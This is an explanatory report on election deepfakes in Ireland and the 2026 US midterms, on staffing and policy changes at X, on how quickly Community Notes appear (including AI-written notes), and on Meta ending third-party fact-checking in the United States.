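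A fake similar to the Slovak recording appeared in the same election. Late on the Tuesday before Friday's vote, a Facebook account called "RTÉ News AI" posted an imitation of the Irish national broadcaster's evening bulletin. According to EDMO Ireland, AI versions of a newsreader and of the candidate Catherine Connolly announced that she had withdrawn, and a fake correspondent said the election was cancelled. Meta removed the page after people had viewed and shared the videos thousands of times, RTÉ's *AI-generated deepfake videos target presidential election* reported. O'Brien and Culloty's count doesn't seem to include that removal, perhaps because Meta acted on someone else's report.

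A YouTube channel with similar videos was still up on Wednesday morning but came down later. Its videos carried a "synthetic" label, which the ones on Facebook lacked. YouTube told RTÉ that it closed the channel for impersonation, even though the videos were labelled as its rule required. O'Brien and Culloty point out that YouTube's label is not part of the video file, so it is lost when someone downloads the video and posts it elsewhere.

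### Disclosure in the 2026 US midterms

American campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). That implies they spent only about $60,000 in 2024.

*Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that by mid-October the Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks political advertising, had found 220 ads made at least partly with AI. More than 70 percent of the videos carried no disclosure, according to Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026). In *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political ads*, Franz and Ridout (2026) attribute the lack of disclosure to the patchwork of state laws.

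The true share without disclosure may well be higher. Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) explains that the group looked for AI ads by checking news coverage, watching for AI visuals and searching for AI disclaimers. The last method finds only ads that disclose AI use, and all three could miss a convincing fake without a disclaimer. The 70 percent figure also doesn't measure how often advertisers broke platform rules. Meta requires advertisers to declare AI use to Meta, not in the video itself, and the rule covers only realistic depictions of people or events, so an AI-drawn cartoon needs no declaration.

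Some of the most deceptive-looking ads did disclose their use of AI. In March 2026 the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee released a video in which an AI version of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate in Texas, speaks to the camera for more than a minute. The AI version reads out Talarico's old social media posts and adds approving remarks such as "So true". The words "AI-generated" appear in the ad, according to the Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns*. Daniel Dale, not O'Sullivan, wrote CNN's story about the ad, *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico as phony videos proliferate*.

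## X under Elon Musk, staff cuts and Meta's change of course

On Friday 4 November 2022, four days before the US midterm elections, Twitter laid off nearly half of its 7,500 employees. Elon Musk had completed his $44 billion purchase of the company the month before. The next day O'Sullivan told CNN viewers that Twitter had tried to fight bogus videos about voter fraud in 2020, and that it had now cut "most, many of the people they have at the company fighting misinformation". A critical article, Fox Business' *Media decries loss of Twitter employees 'charged with protecting the midterm elections'*, quotes the remark and says he claimed the layoffs were meant to coincide with the election. In the words it quotes, he pointed out the timing but didn't call it deliberate.

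O'Sullivan's change from "most" to "many" was a useful correction, because "most" was wrong for Twitter's trust and safety team if Yoel Roth's figure was right. Roth, the company's head of safety and integrity, had tweeted on Friday evening that the layoffs affected about 15 percent of that team, which writes and enforces the platform's content rules.

But Roth's figure of 15 percent probably understates the damage. According to The Washington Post's *Twitter layoffs gutted election information teams days before midterms*, several employees believed that the company had cut its entire curation team, which added context to trending topics and debunked election rumours. Roth's figure may not have included that team. Some of the laid-off staff were due to be on call over the election weekend, and remaining staff had restricted access to the internal moderation tools. One national party committee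 was waiting hours for replies from its contacts at Twitter.

Wagner (2023) reported that at least a dozen more people, in Dublin and Singapore, lost their jobs in January 2023, in cuts that affected the trust and safety team. In August the company, by then called X, announced that it was expanding its safety and elections team. Less than a month later Musk confirmed that he had cut the election integrity team, writing "Yeah, they're gone" and accusing the team of "undermining election integrity".

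The reporting describes cuts to only part of X's election integrity team. The Hill's *Elon Musk makes cuts to X’s election integrity team* (2023) mentions four employees in Dublin, including the team's head, Aaron Rodericks. AFP's *Musk guts X's election integrity teams ahead of major votes* (2023) puts the cut at half of the global team. Both relied on the technology publication The Information.

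*From Free Speech to Violent Rhetoric* (O'Brien and Culloty, 2025), a report on the Irish presidential race, gives a much larger figure, citing Forbes for the claim that Musk fired 80 percent of the engineers working on trust and safety. That figure covers engineers and dates from January 2024, while Roth was describing a whole division after one round of layoffs, so the two don't contradict each other.

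### The suspension of O'Sullivan's account

On 15 December 2022, Twitter suspended O'Sullivan and several other journalists (MPR News, *Twitter suspends several journalists who shared information about Musk's jet*, 2022). The company had just shut down @ElonJet, an account that used public data to track Musk's private jet, and had abruptly changed its policy on such accounts. Many of the suspended reporters had covered the dispute. Musk said at least some of them had received seven-day suspensions for "doxxing" him, or revealing private information about where he was (Tani, *Twitter is suspending several tech journalists who cover Elon Musk*, 2022).

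O'Sullivan said on CNN that night that Musk seemed to be "just stamping out accounts that he doesn't like", IrishCentral reported. Twitter restored all but one of the accounts on 17 December, after Musk held a poll on the question. The International Federation of Journalists wrote that none of the journalists had received an explanation.

O'Sullivan therefore had a personal history with Musk when he analysed Musk's posts in 2024. The article doesn't mention this, and it would have helped readers to know, especially since CNN labelled the piece as analysis. The suspension doesn't cast doubt on the main facts, since anyone could check the view counts and look for a note under the post, but it is a reason to be more careful with his conclusions about Musk.

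### Two AI images of politicians

In June 2023 the presidential campaign of Florida governor Ron DeSantis posted a video attacking Donald Trump, his rival for the Republican nomination. In the video, the words "Real Life Trump" appeared over pictures of Trump hugging Anthony Fauci, the government scientist who became a target for many Republicans during the Covid-19 pandemic. Steve Contorno and O'Sullivan reported in *DeSantis campaign posts fake images of Trump hugging Fauci* that some of the pictures appeared to be AI-generated.

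They concluded that the pictures were AI-generated partly because a reverse image search found no match and the lettering on the White House briefing room wall was jumbled in one of them. Hany Farid, who had also examined the 2020 Pelosi video for CNN, agreed. A person with the campaign replied that the video was a social media post, not a paid advertisement, and that Trump's team had used doctored images too. The campaign had posted the video on a Monday, and a community note appeared under it on Thursday afternoon. The note identified three stills as AI-generated and the rest of the material as authentic.

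On a Monday in September 2024, Musk posted an image of Kamala Harris in a red uniform and a hat with a hammer and sickle. His caption falsely claimed she had vowed to be "a communist dictator on day one" and added, "Can you believe she wears that outfit!?" By Tuesday afternoon, O'Sullivan reported, the post had nearly 60 million views and no Community Note.

The two cases are hard to compare, so it is hard to tell whether X corrected a rival of Trump's and spared its own owner. O'Sullivan gave the view count less than a day after Musk posted, and the DeSantis video didn't have a note that soon after it was posted either.

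The two cases also differed politically, which matters because a note needs support from both sides. Trump's supporters had good reason to want the DeSantis video corrected, and Democrats had little reason to protect DeSantis. A note on the Harris image needed support from raters who usually side with Musk, so its absence could be a result of how X chooses notes rather than special treatment for Musk. Either way, people saw the post without a note. A note that took three days would have come too late for most of the post's large audience.

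O'Sullivan concluded that Musk's posts and the lack of scrutiny they received showed how he had "turned X into a pro-Trump machine". One of the two posts the article discusses in detail was a screenshot suggesting that only "high status males" should take part in government, which Musk called an "interesting observation". The two posts are good evidence of how Musk used his own account, which had 196 million followers, but much weaker evidence of how X treated everyone else's posts.

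### Did the Harris image break X's rule?

O'Sullivan wrote that the image "appeared to violate" X's policy on manipulated content. Mediaite turned this into "clearly violated", which the policy doesn't support.

Under its *Synthetic and manipulated media policy* (2023), X would label or remove a post only if the media in it had been deceptively altered, fabricated or shared, and was likely to cause widespread confusion on public issues, affect public safety or cause serious harm. Memes and satire were generally allowed, "provided these do not cause significant confusion about the authenticity of the media".

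The case for a violation is that the image used AI to depict a real person and Musk's caption treated the outfit as real. Musk's defenders said such posts were satire or not meant seriously. O'Sullivan answered that "Musk is taken seriously", because he controls a major platform and was campaigning for a candidate. That is a good reason to care about the false caption, but the exemption depended on whether people would mistake the picture for a real one. Probably few people thought a presidential candidate had dressed as a Soviet officer, so "appeared to violate" is about as strong a claim as the evidence allows. The parody advertisement with Harris's cloned voice, which Musk had shared in July, is more likely to have been a violation because listeners could easily have thought the voice was hers.

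Defenders of X can also cite figures that CNN data reporter Harry Enten presented in November 2024 on people who regularly got news from X. In 2022, 65 percent were Democrats and 31 percent were Republicans, but by 2024 the split was 48 to 47. According to the Washington Free Beacon's *‘It’s Not Accurate’*, the conservative commentator Scott Jennings cited this on air as evidence that X was the most ideologically balanced platform.

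The figures are evidence against the idea that X had only a right-wing audience. They don't show whether X enforced its rules evenly, because they describe who used the site, not what happened to their posts. Whatever the political mix of its users, a platform could remove only one side's fakes or treat both sides alike. A test of even enforcement would compare how X handled similar fakes about both parties that had similar reach.

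X has since moved the rule into a broader policy. The company told the state in its *California Terms of Service Report* that this was a consolidation that changed no policy language. Yet the current text, X's *Authenticity* (2025), differs from the 2023 version, perhaps because X revised it after the filing. It bans manipulated media shared "as authentic" and replaces the exemption for memes and satire with a general one for sharing "in non-deceptive ways". That would give Musk's defenders at least as strong an argument as before.

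X has also changed the penalties. Its 2023 policy included labels and warning messages, like those Twitter put on Trump's posts in 2020. The current list includes reduced reach, deletion and suspension, but no labels. If X keeps to that list, users who see a fake that X leaves up will mostly have to rely on Community Notes for a correction.

X has been stricter about war footage. In March 2026 it announced that creators who post AI-generated conflict footage without labelling it would lose their share of advertising revenue for 90 days, and permanently after a second violation, according to The Source's *X Introduces Penalties for Creators Posting Misleading AI War ‘Content’* (2026). The rule does not cover election fakes.

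### How often notes appear, and how quickly

Most proposed notes never appear. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) examined 437,396 notes from November 2022 to July 2024 and found that X displayed 10 percent of them. About 30 percent of those later disappeared as more ratings came in, so only 7 percent of all the notes stayed up. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.8 million notes and found a similar figure of 11.5 percent. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) found that the share of notes rated helpful had been broadly falling since May 2024.

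These figures make the system look somewhat worse than it is, because many notes shouldn't appear. Some repeat one another, and contributors often write notes just to argue that a post needs no correction. Counting posts makes more sense. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of research on the programme, cites a finding that 91 percent of posts with at least one proposed note never got one that was rated helpful, though some of those posts may have been accurate.

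Notes are also slow. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found that they appeared an average of 65.7 hours after the original post. The DeSantis video's three-day wait for a note was therefore fairly ordinary, although a few very late notes can raise an average. The delay matters because notes seem to work once they are visible. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report that one study found reposts fell by 46 percent after a note appeared.

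Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at X's parent company, describe X's attempt to fix the shortage of notes. Since September 2025, outside developers and X's own team have been able to run AI programs that propose notes, which human contributors then rate in the usual way. By September 2026, the number of notes shown each day had risen by 86 percent. X's own AI program wrote 52 percent of the notes shown in June 2026. When the program and another writer both proposed notes on the same post, the program's note came first 60 percent of the time.

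AI-written notes should help most where nobody has got round to writing one. They do much less for partisan election claims, where the difficulty is reaching agreement. Renée DiResta, who has studied election rumours for years, built an AI note writer for the 2026 midterms. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes false claims, amplified by Musk, that officials had rigged the ballot count in the Los Angeles mayoral election. Fact-checkers responded quickly, and both people and AI programs proposed notes, but none got enough support across the political divide to appear. She also found that many state and local government websites block bots, so her program often had to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to publish what officials had already announced.

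Tests on election posts fit her experience. In October 2026 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported that 93.1 percent of the posts it identified as spreading false claims about the midterms had no note. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that 13 posts had one, which implies a sample of about 188. According to NewsGuard, Musk had made at least four false claims about the election, and none carried a note. NewsGuard chose the posts, so the percentage doesn't apply to election falsehoods in general, but its sample is from after the increase in AI-written notes.

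In Ireland, O'Brien and Culloty had looked at 127 posts in which the fighter Conor McGregor promoted his bid for the presidency in 2025. They judged that 74 contained political misinformation. Contributors proposed notes on 23 of the 127, and X showed none of those notes. Most of these posts, like those NewsGuard examined, made false claims in words. Political opponents may find it easier to agree about a fake image, as the DeSantis case suggests, because they can note that AI made it without judging the politician.

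### Meta ends fact-checking in the United States

On 7 January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced in a video that the company would end third-party fact-checking in the United States and replace it with notes modelled on X's. His main reasons were that fact-checkers had been "too politically biased" and had destroyed more trust than they created, especially in the United States, and that Meta's moderation systems made too many mistakes. He said that wrongly censoring even 1 percent of posts would affect millions of people. He called the recent elections a "cultural tipping point" towards free expression.

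The second argument has little to do with fact-checking. Catalanello and Sanders (2025), writing for PolitiFact, one of the ten American partners affected, pointed out that fact-checkers could not remove posts, which Meta stated in bold type on its own website. Neil Brown, president of the Poynter Institute, which owns PolitiFact, said that fact-checkers "never censored anything" and that Meta "always held the cards". He was right about removal, but people who consider demotion censorship had grounds to object. However, Meta had designed that penalty and could have dropped it while keeping the fact-checks.

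The charge of bias is harder to assess because Zuckerberg offered no evidence for it. Alan Duke of Lead Stories, which had rated both Pelosi videos, said Meta had never raised the matter in his company's six years in the programme. "In fact, we would have lost our contract if they suspected it," he told CNN's Stelter and Reilly in *Fact-checkers, targeted by MAGA loyalists, blast Zuckerberg’s assertion their work was ‘biased’*. Lead Stories learned of the decision from media reports and a press release (Schenk, 2025, *Meta Ends Third-Party Fact-Checking Partnership in the U.S*). These organisations had a strong incentive to defend their work because they were losing income from Meta. But Meta had access to eight years of their ratings and could have published examples of bias if it had found a pattern.

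O'Sullivan's part in this story is small. CNN's article, by Stelter and Reilly, summarised what he had heard in interviews at Trump rallies. Supporters there resented fact-checks on Facebook, described content moderation as censorship and trusted Trump over anyone who tried to check his claims. The interviews support Zuckerberg's point that some people distrusted fact-checkers, although people who attend rallies are among a candidate's most committed supporters. The interviews don't show that the ratings were unfair.

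Fact-checks can work even on people who distrust them. Catalanello and Sanders cite a 2024 study in *Nature Human Behaviour* in which warning labels reduced belief in false news by nearly 13 percent and sharing of it by nearly 17 percent among people who distrusted fact-checkers.

Politics may have played a part in Meta's decision. Trump had threatened to send Zuckerberg to prison, and the two men had met after Trump's victory. On the day of the announcement, Contorno, O'Sullivan's co-author on the DeSantis story, asked Trump whether Zuckerberg was responding to those threats. Trump said, "Probably, yeah," but that was only his opinion, and he had an interest in appearing influential.

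The 2026 midterms were the first nationwide American vote under the new system. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, collected 6,519 notes that appeared on Facebook, Instagram and Threads in the month before the election. He used an AI model to sort them by subject and checked a sample by hand, agreeing with the model 90 percent of the time. About a quarter (1,669) were about US politics. Some corrected politicians, whom Meta had exempted from fact-checking under the old system. But many of the notes offered opinions or unnecessary context instead of fact-checks.

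Meta told Mantzarlis that it publishes an average of 240 notes a day, which is very few for three platforms of that size. Researchers have worked out how many proposed notes fail on X, but nobody outside Meta can do the same for its platforms because the company releases only the successful notes. According to Meta's Oversight Board, the company had promised to publish data "on par" with X's.

Meta still works with fact-checkers outside the United States, but it may soon stop in some places. In September 2026 it began testing notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America as a step towards replacing its fact-checking programme there. The Oversight Board has said notes are not an adequate replacement. Meta has not said when it will make the change official.
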